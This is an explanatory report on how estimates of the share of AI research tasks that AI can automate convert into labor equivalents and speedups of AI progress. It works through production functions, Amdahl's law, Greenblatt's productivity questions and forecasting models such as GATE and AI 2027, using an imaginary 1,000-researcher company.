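# Research labor equivalents: converting automated task shares into AI progress speedups

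## Task shares, speedup multipliers and the labor count between them

AI companies use their existing AI systems to build new ones. These systems write code, monitor experiments and help analyze results, so the pace of AI progress depends partly on how capable AI already is. People who model that progress have mostly quantified this help by estimating either the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do or how many times faster research goes with the systems than without them.

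The labor equivalent of a mix of people and AI systems is the amount of unassisted human research labor that would be just as useful. One can state it as extra people, faster people or better people. A manager can easily picture this number ("these tools are worth 400 more researchers"). Economists' models of research also take labor as an input, so the labor equivalent is calculated from the task share and then used to calculate the speedup.

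An imaginary AI company has 1,000 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, or 40,000 research hours in total. Before it had any AI tools, it spent half of those hours on coding and the other half on choosing and designing experiments, interpreting the results and discussing the work. It also has a fixed stock of chips for running experiments.

Suppose a company's head of engineering says that AI can do half of its research tasks, and its chief scientist says that progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. The automated task share, f, is the fraction of research work that AI can do, with each task weighted by the hours people spent on it before AI arrived. In this company, AI can do tasks that used to take 20,000 of the 40,000 weekly hours, so f = 0.5. The progress multiplier is the company's actual speed divided by the speed it would have without AI, which nobody observes. The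 scientist puts this multiplier at 2.

Automating half of the research tasks (f = 0.5) can double the rate of progress, but the speedup can also be smaller or larger. If the company's experiments already queue for chips, the researchers whose coding the AI now does can think up more experiments, but these lengthen the queue and progress hardly changes. If AI systems instead do their half of the tasks in a hundred times the old volume, and a great deal of extra code turns out to be useful, the rate of progress could more than double.

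The speedup does not determine the task share either. An assistant that cannot finish any task on its own, but makes every researcher twice as fast at all of them, could double the pace of research with f at zero.

### One model of each kind

The standard example of a model built on task shares is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an early formal model of AI takeoff, AI's transition from economically important to transformative. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Automation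 also requires running enough copies of the AI to replace the people who now do the work, so an AI may be able to perform a task without being able to automate it. At each step, the model computes the size of the largest AI training run, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms, and converts that size into a share of tasks. In Davidson's central case, AI that can do every task takes 10,000 times more training than AI that can do 20 percent of them. The task share determines how much extra research gets done, and that research improves the software and chips used in the next training run.

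*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, assigns a multiplier directly to each of four milestones. A superhuman coder, which does the coding work of the best human engineer but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers, gets 5. A superhuman AI researcher gets 25, a superintelligent AI researcher 250, and artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, 2,000. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research on algorithms with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, with little added computing power in either case. To forecast the time between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would need and shorten that time according to the multiplier. They give four years as a typical figure for humans to get from the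 superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. With a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25 along the way, their simulation gives a median of about 0.3 years.

That calculation doesn't require a count of automated tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but argue that research as a whole speeds up far less because people still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. They reach an overall speedup of 5 by guessing the separate gains from wasting less computing, running smaller experiments and using chips better across projects, then combining them. They also describe an AI that is poor at carrying out experiments but superb at choosing them. Its better choices alone could more than double the pace of research, even if carrying out experiments had filled half of the researchers' time.

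Both models now have successors. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's model to cover automation across the whole economy. Davidson later co-wrote Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which, like the multiplier models, takes an initial speedup from automating AI research as given. It then calculates whether progress accelerates or slows. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025, revised 2026) replaced the models behind AI 2027. It is a hybrid that includes a share of automated coding tasks and produces a speedup as an output.

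### The chain from share to speed

Getting from the engineer's claim to the scientist's takes four conversions:

task share → labor equivalent → research effort → rate of algorithmic progress → overall progress multiplier

The imaginary company illustrates all four, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose AI can do exactly the coding half of the work and supplies as much code as anyone needs. All 1,000 researchers move to the other half and do twice as much of it as before, while the AI systems produce twice as much code to match. The company gets as much research labor as 1,000 unassisted people would supply if they worked at double speed. Its uplift, the labor equivalent with AI divided by the labor without it, is 2.

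Research effort combines labor with research taste (skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments) and experiment compute (the computing power used to try out ideas). The company has no more chips than before, so its effort rises by less than its labor, say by a factor of 1.4.

The rate of algorithmic progress depends on research effort and on how far the algorithms have already come, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. When AI tools first arrive, the algorithms have not yet changed, so 1.4 times the effort produces 1.4 times the rate of progress. A year later, progress may be slower with the same effort.

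The last step accounts for the company's purchases of new chips. Its AI systems improve through better algorithms and bigger training runs, and the AI tools have sped up only the algorithmic progress. The overall multiplier is about 1.2.

So one company can truthfully report 50 percent, 2, 1.4 and 1.2, and people might casually describe any of the last three as "how much AI is speeding us up". The terms used in the literature make these figures easy to confuse. The AI Futures Project has renamed its progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", while Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, uses "researcher uplift" for the gain in a researcher's own output. Kwa distinguishes this from the speedup of R&D as a whole, which also depends on compute.

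Davidson's model starts from task shares, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland give a speedup multiplier for algorithmic progress. Comparing the two requires converting through the labor count, and each conversion needs a rule for combining its inputs.

### Production functions and elasticities

Economists call such a rule a production function. It gives the quantity of output for any quantities of the inputs. Kwa applies one to the imaginary company's split between coding and all other work. Let C be the amount of coding the company does and N the amount of non-coding work, with C, N and research output all equal to 1 before AI. If AI multiplies C by four and N stays the same, the production function determines how much more research the company produces.

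If code (C) and other work (N) are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, quadrupling code alone does not raise output. This is the Leontief function, in which output equals the smaller of the two inputs, so here it stays at min(C, N) = min(4, 1) = 1.

A Cobb-Douglas function raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal weights, output is C^0.5 × N^0.5, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. More code always raises output, but each doubling of code raises it by only 41 percent.

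The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers both cases and everything between and beyond them:

Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, a is the weight on coding (0.5 in this company), and ρ sets how well one input can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 the two are perfect substitutes, so only their weighted total matters. Kwa's example of close substitutes is butter and margarine. As ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as ρ falls toward minus infinity it becomes Leontief. Many writers instead quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

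| Function | ρ | σ | Output with 4× coding | Output with 100× coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| CES, substitutes | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 30.25 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | ∞ | 2.5 | 50.5 |

With four times the coding, the rows from ρ = −1 downward are fairly close together, but with a hundred times the coding they are far apart. Output has a ceiling when ρ is negative (2 in the second row, however much code the company gets) and no ceiling when ρ is zero or positive. Results from a modest amount of AI help are therefore little evidence of which row the company is in, although the row makes an enormous difference to output once AI labor becomes abundant.

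The table keeps non-coding work at its old level, but real researchers would shift their hours to it. If coding took no human time and all 1,000 people moved to non-coding work, N would rise to 2, and even the Leontief company would double its output, though it could go no further. This is the doubling of labor in the chain above.

Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity, as distinct from an elasticity of substitution, as the percentage change in an output when one input grows by one percent and the others stay fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas company, the elasticity of output with respect to coding is 0.5, so one percent more code produces half a percent more research. This elasticity equals the exponent on coding and stays at 0.5 no matter how much code there is. In the CES company with ρ = −1, it also starts at 0.5, but it falls to 0.2 once coding has quadrupled and to about 0.01 once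 coding has grown a hundredfold. People who talk about bottlenecks in research usually mean an elasticity that shrinks toward zero as one input grows relative to the others.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how the mix of inputs responds to the relative time they take. If a unit of code comes to take one percent less time relative to a unit of other work, a company that allocates its hours well will raise its ratio of code to other work by σ percent. At σ = 1, the extra code uses up exactly the time saved, so researchers still spend half their week on coding. As coding gets faster, they spend less of their week on it if σ is below 1 and more if σ is above 1.

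The next step uses the same functions to combine labor with experiment compute. The factor of 1.4 for research effort came from a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents. When labor doubles and compute stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 1.41.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

This research produces better algorithms, and modelers usually measure the improvement by the computing power it saves. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) needed to reach a given level of capability. If the company needed 1,000 units of compute last year to train a system of a certain quality, and new methods let it train an equally good one with 500, its algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed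 to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 because of algorithmic progress.

The AI Futures Project points out that defining efficiency requires first choosing a measure of capability, because a new method may save much more compute on one test than on another.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. On this accounting, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on a training run as doubling the number of chips. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add, which makes the last step of the conversion easy to compute.

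Suppose that without AI help the imaginary company doubles both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency every year, so its effective compute doubles twice a year. AI tools that make algorithmic progress 1.4 times faster raise this to 2.4 doublings a year, for an overall multiplier of 1.2 (2.4 divided by 2). Kokotajlo and Lifland assign the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 on algorithmic progress, which would give this company six doublings a year and an overall multiplier of 3.

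## What a researcher equivalent is

Researcher equivalents, the labor count used to convert task shares into speedups, resemble an older measure in growth economics. Many growth models multiply the number of "effective researchers" by how much each one achieves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to argue that research effort has risen substantially while its productivity has fallen sharply. The paper estimates that the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

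Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of effective researchers by dividing total spending on research and development by a scientist's wage. This gives the number of scientists the money could hire if it bought nothing else. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay for the OECD, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000 (all adjusted for inflation). It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 actual scientists in both years. The other half buys equipment and materials, and comes to $20,000 per scientist in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000. The number of effective researchers therefore stays the same even though spending on equipment and materials per scientist quadruples.

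Dividing by a wage also hides changes in the quality of researchers over time. Suppose salaries rose because the scientists of 2000 were better trained and each got twice as much done. The count would still be 1,000, and the improvement would look like a rise in research productivity, as if ideas had become easier to find. Within a single year, the method treats pay as a measure of quality, so someone on twice the going wage counts as two researchers whether or not she does twice as much.

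This method values AI at its price. If the imaginary company pays each of its 1,000 researchers $400,000 a year and spends $40 million a year on AI tools, the method counts the tools as 100 effective researchers, whether they do the work of ten people or a thousand. The labor equivalent has to measure what the tools contribute instead.

### Four questions for a manager

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to pin this contribution down. The AI company Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and he could not tell what the company meant by it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, he separated four things that people might mean by such a number. Each one amounts to a question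 for a manager:

- Serial labor acceleration: "If you lost your AI tools, but everyone at the company became X times faster, at what X would you not mind the swap?"
- Parallel labor acceleration: "If you lost your AI tools, but the company had X times as many people, with the same spread of skills and the same knowledge of the company, at what X would you not mind the swap?"
- Current work acceleration: "If the company had to do all of last week's work again without AI, how many times longer would it take?"
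- Fraction of work done by AI: "How much of last week's work did the AI do?"

The serial and parallel questions are indifference tests. At X = 1 the manager would refuse, because she would be giving up useful tools for nothing. At X = 100 she would probably accept at once. The X in between at which she has no preference is the AI's labor equivalent, as a multiple of her current staff. The speedup in the serial question covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Greenblatt describes it as employees who work four hours for every hour that passes, without burning out or working less well. He also tells the manager to consider only productivity and ignore safety.

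The manager herself weighs the different tasks and how coding combines with the rest of the work, so the test doesn't require a task list or a formula. But nobody can run the comparison, so her answer is a judgment.

METR (2026) asked individual technical workers similar questions in a survey. It asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as what they delivered last month. It also asked how many copies of them, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

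For a given X, Greenblatt considers the parallel version much less useful than the serial one. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, faster people complete the sequence sooner, but extra people may have to wait, and they also have to coordinate. A manager should therefore ask for a larger increase in headcount than in speed before giving up the same AI tools.

### One week at the company

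Suppose the company's researchers still do the coding, but AI makes each hour of it four times as productive and doesn't help with the other half of their work. A unit of either kind of work is what a researcher could do in an hour without AI. If the value of the week's work is √(code × other work), a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, researchers still divide their time equally between coding and other work.

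| The week | Code | Other work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, no AI | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 people with AI | 80,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 people at double speed, no AI | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The manager is indifferent between the last two rows, so the serial labor acceleration is 2.

For the parallel question, suppose she thinks 4,000 people would get as much done as her 1,000 would at double speed, allowing for coordination and waiting. The parallel labor acceleration is then 4. The 4,000 figure depends on how well research divides among people, which she has to estimate separately.

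Last week's work consisted of 80,000 units of code and 20,000 units of other work. Without AI, it would have taken 100,000 hours. The company spent 40,000 hours, so the current work acceleration is 2.5.

Finally, suppose that the AI wrote 90 percent of the lines of code. A manager might report that figure, or she might report the AI's share of all the work, measured in the hours it would have taken by hand. That share is 72,000 of 100,000 hours, or 72 percent. Neither percentage converts easily into a speedup. People still spend half their week telling the AI what to write and checking the result, so they don't get ten times as much done just because the AI does 90 percent of the work. Greenblatt warns that, depending on how one measures it, AI doing 90 percent of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

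So the same week yields 2, 4, 2.5 and 90 percent, and the company could announce any of them as its productivity gain from AI.

### Tasks that only AI makes worth doing

Last week's work gives a higher figure (2.5) than the serial test (2) because AI changed which work the company chose to do. Before AI, nobody would have written 80,000 units of code in a week, so asking how long that would take by hand means asking about a plan the company would never have adopted.

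METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift in a note on how people switch between tasks. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI. At the company, the old week's work would now take 25,000 hours instead of 40,000, an uplift of 1.6. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer today's work would take without AI, which is also what Greenblatt's current work acceleration measures. Here it is 2.5. Uplift in value is how many times more the work is worth with AI than without it, which here is 2.

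This ordering follows from the company's choices. With AI, the company could do 1.6 times its pre-AI work, in the same proportions, in a 40,000-hour week. It chose a different mix last week, so last week's work must be worth at least 1.6 times as much as a pre-AI week's work. Before AI, the company could have done 40 percent of last week's work in 40,000 hours. It preferred its pre-AI mix, so last week's work cannot be worth more than 2.5 times as much as a pre-AI week's work.

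*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the ordering holds whenever doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the total value of the work. The result comes from the theory of price indices, in which economists use a household's old and new shopping baskets to put upper and lower bounds on the true change in its cost of living.

The range between the measures widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. METR's example is a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), and values the output by the same square-root formula. If AI lets the engineer write pull requests twice as fast, the three measures are 33, 41 and 50 percent. If it lets the engineer write them five times as fast, the measures are 67, 124 and 200 percent.

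The gap is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because they take little work with AI. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

Suppose the imaginary company's researchers spend 1,000 of their 40,000 weekly hours on dashboards that would take 30 times as long by hand, and spend the other 39,000 hours as before. Without AI, the dashboards would take 30,000 hours and everything else 97,500, so the current work acceleration rises from 2.5 to about 3.2. If the dashboards would take 300 times as long by hand, it rises to about 9.9. The company may be no better off in either case. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that there is no upper limit on how much this measure can overstate the benefit.

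Nobody built these dashboards before AI, which suggests that they were not worth 30 hours of hand labor for each hour they take now. But researchers build them today, so they are presumably worth at least the time they take. Kwa uses this reasoning to set a minimum value for such code. Most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so each hour it would take by hand must be worth at least 4 percent of an hour of ordinary coding. The current work question doesn't account for this range and counts every dashboard as the full time it would take by hand. This may partly explain why the median respondent to METR's survey reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value.

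All of this assumes that people divide their time sensibly. METR notes that people act on the speedup they believe they get, and may also use AI to learn how to use it or because they expect it to improve. If these motives are strong enough, the ordering can reverse.

### Faster people would do different work

In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a reader argued that current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI are close to useless, because both ignore how AI changes what a company does. The reader thought the serial and parallel versions were better but still not ideal. Writing code by hand would still take sped-up people much more effort, so they would write less code than normal-speed people with AI and do more of other kinds of work.

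The table above confirms this. The double-speed staff write half as much code as the staff with AI and do twice as much of everything else. But the manager only has to judge whether the two weeks are equally valuable, and different weeks can be. Cunningham and Whitfill's definition of uplift in value explicitly allows for the change. It takes the least time people without AI would need to produce the value people now produce, choosing their tasks freely, and divides it by the time people now spend. For the company, that is 80,000 hours divided by 40,000, which again gives 2. The reader's objection therefore doesn't undermine the test, but it does show how much the manager has to judge. Two managers could agree on every recorded hour and line of code and still give different values of X, because they disagree about what extra code is worth compared with extra thinking.

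The answer can also depend on which output the manager tries to match. Suppose, contrary to the square-root formula, that the company needs exactly 20,000 hours of other work a week however ambitious its research is, and that more ambitious research only takes more code. To match the output it had before AI, it needs 25,000 hours with AI and 40,000 without, a ratio of 1.6. To match its present output, it needs 40,000 hours with AI and 100,000 without, a ratio of 2.5. Greenblatt's serial question starts from the present output, so its answer is 2.5. Cunningham and Whitfill show that the two ratios are equal when doubling every kind of work doubles the value.

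The test has more serious trouble with AI work that doesn't replace anything people would do. Greenblatt proposed a version of the serial measure in an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A commenter there pointed out that companies train reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before they answer) partly on data and grades that other AI systems produce. Without AI to produce these, staff working at double speed might not be able to build an equally good model. On a literal reading, the fairly weak AI that graded the answers may already have been worth more than doubling the staff's speed.

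Greenblatt replied that he meant only the work that employees would otherwise or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The commenter answered that, under this narrower definition, an AI could set off very rapid progress and still have a labor equivalent below 2, because it might be mediocre at the usual tasks but extremely good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term. The indifference test therefore works well where AI does work that people could do, but less well as progress depends more on work that no company would give to people.

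### What a figure must specify

A statement such as "our AI is worth twice our staff" leaves several things open, besides whether it means speed or headcount.

Anyone who gives a figure has to say which workforce it refers to, and when. A thousand extra researchers would double a company of 1,000 but add only a third to one of 3,000, so the same number of people becomes a smaller multiple as the company hires. The choice of staff matters too. Greenblatt explains a fourfold gain in terms of speeding up a company's technical employees, but his list of definitions refers to speeding up everyone at the company.

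The comparison also needs a rule about which AI the people without modern tools may use. Greenblatt's April 2026 questions allow either no AI or only the AI of 2020, and his earlier definition allows systems public in January 2023. If the January 2023 tools made staff 1.1 times as fast as they were without AI, and today's tools make them twice as fast as the January 2023 tools did, the uplift over no AI is 2.2.

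Greenblatt's April questions leave out computing power, which matters in two ways. First, the AI systems run on chips. If the company uses 20,000 of its 100,000 chips to run them and the rest for experiments, then without AI it could give its experiments 25 percent more computing power. A comparison that leaves those 20,000 chips idle makes the AI look more useful than it is. Second, in the parallel version, the manager must know whether the 4,000 people would share the chips that 1,000 use now, since she would want fewer people if each brought chips along. Greenblatt's earlier definition instead limits spending on running the AI to the amount the company spends on salaries. Under Bloom and colleagues' method, spending that much would double the company's measured labor, whatever the AI achieved.

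The quality of the added researchers also has to stay fixed, or the same AI could have several labor equivalents. In Greenblatt's parallel question, the newcomers have the same spread of skills as the current staff. The manager would need fewer of them if they were all as good as the company's best researcher, and more if they were all new graduates.

Greenblatt's earlier definition also gives the staff a reasonable period, for example six months, to build the AI into their work. Otherwise a new system might score badly only because nobody has learned to use it.

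With these details, the imaginary company could say that its AI systems have a serial labor equivalent of 2, compared with the same 1,000 researchers using no AI, with the same total stock of chips and after six months of practice.

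## From a share of automated tasks to equivalent labor

The manager at the imaginary company found a labor equivalent by judging that two weeks of work were equally valuable. She can't do that for AI systems that don't exist yet, so AI forecasters calculate the labor equivalent from the share of research tasks that AI can do.

The calculation uses the number of people (L), the automated task share (f), the number of AI workers (A), and ρ, which sets how well tasks substitute for one another. One AI worker is the amount of AI that can do as much of a task as one person would. The calculation includes A as well as f because an AI that can write code is of little use to a company whose chips can run only a few copies of it.

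### Spreading workers over tasks

Imagine the company's research tasks as a line from 0 to 1, starting with the tasks that are easiest for AI. Each task takes up as much of the line as it took of people's hours before AI. AI workers can do the tasks between 0 and f, and people can do all of them. If T_i is the number of workers per unit of line at point i, a CES function combines the tasks into a single quantity:

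E = (∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The integral adds up the tasks along the line. Without AI, the company does best by spreading its 1,000 people evenly, so T_i is 1,000 everywhere and E is 1,000. With 2,000 unassisted people, E would be 2,000. So E converts any mix of people and AI into an equivalent number of unassisted people. The formula leaves out the coordination and waiting that make extra people less useful than extra speed.

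Suppose f = 0.5 and the company has 1,000 people and 400 AI workers. With 1,400 unassisted people, it would put 700 on each half of the tasks. It can match that by putting the 400 AI workers and 300 people on the half that AI can do, and the other 700 people on the rest. The labor equivalent is therefore L + A = 1,400. It would also be 1,400 if f were 0.9, so the company would gain from more AI workers but not from teaching the AI new kinds of tasks.

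This holds until there are more AI workers than the tasks AI can do require. An even spread puts f(L + A) workers on those tasks, so the condition is A ≤ f(L + A), or A ≤ fL/(1 − f). With 1,000 people, the limit is 1,000 AI workers at f = 0.5 and 9,000 at f = 0.9.

Beyond the limit, all the people move to the remaining tasks, where there are L/(1 − f) of them per unit of line. The AI workers crowd into their own part, at A/f per unit. Putting both into the CES function gives:

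E = [(1 − f)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ + f^(1−ρ)·A^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If f = 0.5 and ρ = −2, the tasks are fairly strong complements (σ = 1/3), and at the limit, 1,000 people and 1,000 AI workers are worth 2,000 people. With 10,000 AI workers, the sum in the brackets is 0.125 × (1,000⁻² + 10,000⁻²), so ten times as much AI labor raises the labor equivalent by only about 40 percent, to about 2,814 people.

When ρ is negative, the AI term shrinks toward zero as A grows, which leaves a ceiling:

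E_max = L·(1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The ceiling for this company is about 2,828, so its first 10,000 AI workers bring it within 1 percent of that limit.

### Amdahl's law

As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the exponent in the ceiling approaches −1 and the ceiling becomes L/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law from parallel computing. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be split among processors, adding processors can't make the program run more than ten times as fast. Similarly, if people must still do a tenth of the research and all tasks must grow in fixed proportions, AI can't multiply the company's labor by more than ten.

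At the other extreme, as ρ approaches 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas and the labor equivalent is (L/(1 − f))^(1−f) × (A/f)^f. The labor equivalent then has no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in AI workers multiplies it by 3.2 at f = 0.5 and by 7.9 at f = 0.9.

| f | AI workers | Fixed proportions | ρ = −2 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,814 | 6,325 |
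| 0.5 | Unlimited | 2,000 | 2,828 | No ceiling |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,983 | 10,995 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 30,529 | 87,334 |
| 0.9 | Unlimited | 10,000 | 31,623 | No ceiling |

When ρ = −2, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 almost quadruples the labor equivalent with 10,000 AI workers but does not change it with 1,000.

At ρ = −2 the ceiling is higher than Amdahl's because plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. For example, a company might run twenty variations of an experiment because nobody has time to work out which one is best. Kwa points out that if non-coding work took half of people's time and is a strict bottleneck, useful code output can at most double. So either the proportions aren't fixed or much of the code in the eightfold rise that Anthropic reported adds little.

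Amdahl's law already assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't do. If everyone stayed on their old tasks, the remaining tasks would get no more labor than before, and the ceiling would be L·(1 − f)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −2, this lowers the ceiling from 2,828 to 1,414 for f = 0.5, and from 31,623 to 3,162 for f = 0.9. If the tasks also had to be done in fixed proportions, there would be no gain.

### The formula in GATE and the AI Futures Model

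When f rises, AI can do more kinds of tasks, which economists call the extensive margin of automation. They call a rise in AI labor on each task the intensive margin. Epoch AI's *GATE* has an equation for each.

In GATE, f depends on the effective compute behind the AI. It starts to rise once that compute is within a set factor, called the FLOP gap, of the amount needed for full automation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). From there until full automation, f rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and f starts at 20 percent, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so an AI with a hundredth of the compute needed for full automation can do 60 percent of tasks.

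GATE measures the intensive margin in "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power one human-equivalent worker needs, which grows exponentially with the task's difficulty. An AI with less training than a task requires may still be able to do it by using more computing power each time, up to a maximum. So f depends partly on how much a company is willing to spend on running its AI, and an AI worker costs more on some tasks than on others. The derivation above assumes a single stock of interchangeable AI workers and leaves out both effects.

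GATE adds together the people and digital workers on each task, then combines the tasks with the same CES function, restricted to negative ρ. By default, people move freely to the remaining tasks, which Epoch AI considers relatively aggressive. Users can instead assume that nobody moves, which Epoch AI considers extremely conservative. Epoch AI says the choice typically has only a modest effect on the path of economic growth. One likely reason is that f keeps rising in GATE, and once it reaches 1, no tasks remain for people to move to.

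GATE's labor equivalent covers work throughout the economy. Software research in the model depends on how much is spent on it, and there is no separate list of research tasks. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation and considers its numerical predictions much less reliable.

The AI Futures Model applies the formula to coding inside an AI company. For each coding task, it adds human labor to AI labor, which is the computing power assigned to the task multiplied by an efficiency. The efficiency is zero until AI can do the task and keeps rising after that, so the company can gain AI labor without buying more chips. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 100 percent at a milestone called the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 release of the model used a default ρ of −2 for combining coding tasks, as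 in the example above. The model then discounts the resulting coding labor for crowding and combines it with experiment compute.

The AI Futures Project sets its curve so that the model reproduces an estimate of the current coding uplift. Epoch AI chooses GATE's starting share so that computing spending in the model matches actual spending as a share of the economy. Neither starts from a count of the tasks that AI can do today, so the value of f depends on the formula used to infer it. If abundant AI labor has doubled a company's labor equivalent, a modeler who assumes fixed proportions will infer that AI can do 50 percent of the tasks, while one who uses ρ = −2 will infer 37 percent.

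### The objection to AI 2027

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions whether progress multipliers can get as high as the 2,000 reached in Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast. It argues that such multipliers require AI to speed up nearly every part of the research, including collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and running experiments. In the comments, the author gives an example with 200 activities. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them and somewhat better at 40, but no help with the last ten, and those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, progress can't go more than 100 times as fast.

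This is the ceiling for f = 0.99 in fixed proportions. If tasks substitute for one another as much as they do at ρ = −2, the same 1 percent allows a factor of 1,000. Working backwards from the multipliers gives the largest share of research that people could still be doing at each milestone:

| Multiplier | Fixed proportions | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 34% |
| 25 | 4% | 12% |
| 250 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
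| 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.6% |

These shares assume unlimited AI labor and progress that speeds up as much as labor grows. Progress normally speeds up by less than that, so the true limits are tighter. Partial substitution weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since even at ρ = −2, people could be left with only about one hour in 160 of the original work when the multiplier reached 2,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this kind of objection with the example of an AI that is poor at running experiments but superb at choosing them. The essay's author replies that the example treats progress as the product of two factors, so a gain in one always makes up for a lack of gain in the other. In this report's terms, Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed something close to a Cobb-Douglas function. The author thinks real research has many different activities and that a company can't work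 around every bottleneck.

Commenters made the stronger reply that from the second milestone on, nothing is left that only people can do. The AI is by then a superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as able to do the job of the best human researcher, only faster and in large numbers. With f = 1, the labor equivalent is L + A, and Amdahl's law no longer limits it. The definition also has these AIs working at 30 times human speed. One commenter pointed out that even if they were no better than people at the ten hardest activities, and extra copies didn't help, they would finish those activities 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

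The author accepted that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but still thought that speed and numbers can't always replace quality. Many fast AIs that choose experiments badly might be of little use, and people would still have to choose the experiments. This concern applies to the period before AI matches the best researchers at everything. The commenter concluded that their real disagreement was about how long it would take to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and thought that only a shortage of computing power could limit speedups as large as 1,000.

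### Delegation and review

In all of these formulas, AI can either do a task alone or not do it at all. In practice, people often give a task to an AI, answer its questions and check the result. The AI Futures Project's developers describe their task-based method as standard in economics but not necessarily good. They think a more detailed model of delegation and review would be more accurate, but they didn't finish one in time for the launch.

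According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has encountered Amdahl's law in its own work, because human code review has become the constraint as its AI model Claude writes more code.

A small change to the formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose AI labor is unlimited, but people must spend a fraction r of the original time on each delegated task, to specify the work and check it. In fixed proportions, the uplift is then 1/(1 − f + f·r). In the general case it is:

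uplift = [1 − f + f·r^(ρ/(ρ−1))]^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With f = 0.9 and no supervision, the uplift is 10 in fixed proportions and about 32 at ρ = −2. If supervision takes a tenth of the time each automated task originally took, the uplift falls to 5.3 in fixed proportions and 6.3 at ρ = −2, so the value of ρ makes little difference. The uplift falls much more at ρ = −2 because the extra gain there came from using large amounts of AI work to make up for scarce human work, and each additional piece of AI work now takes some human time.

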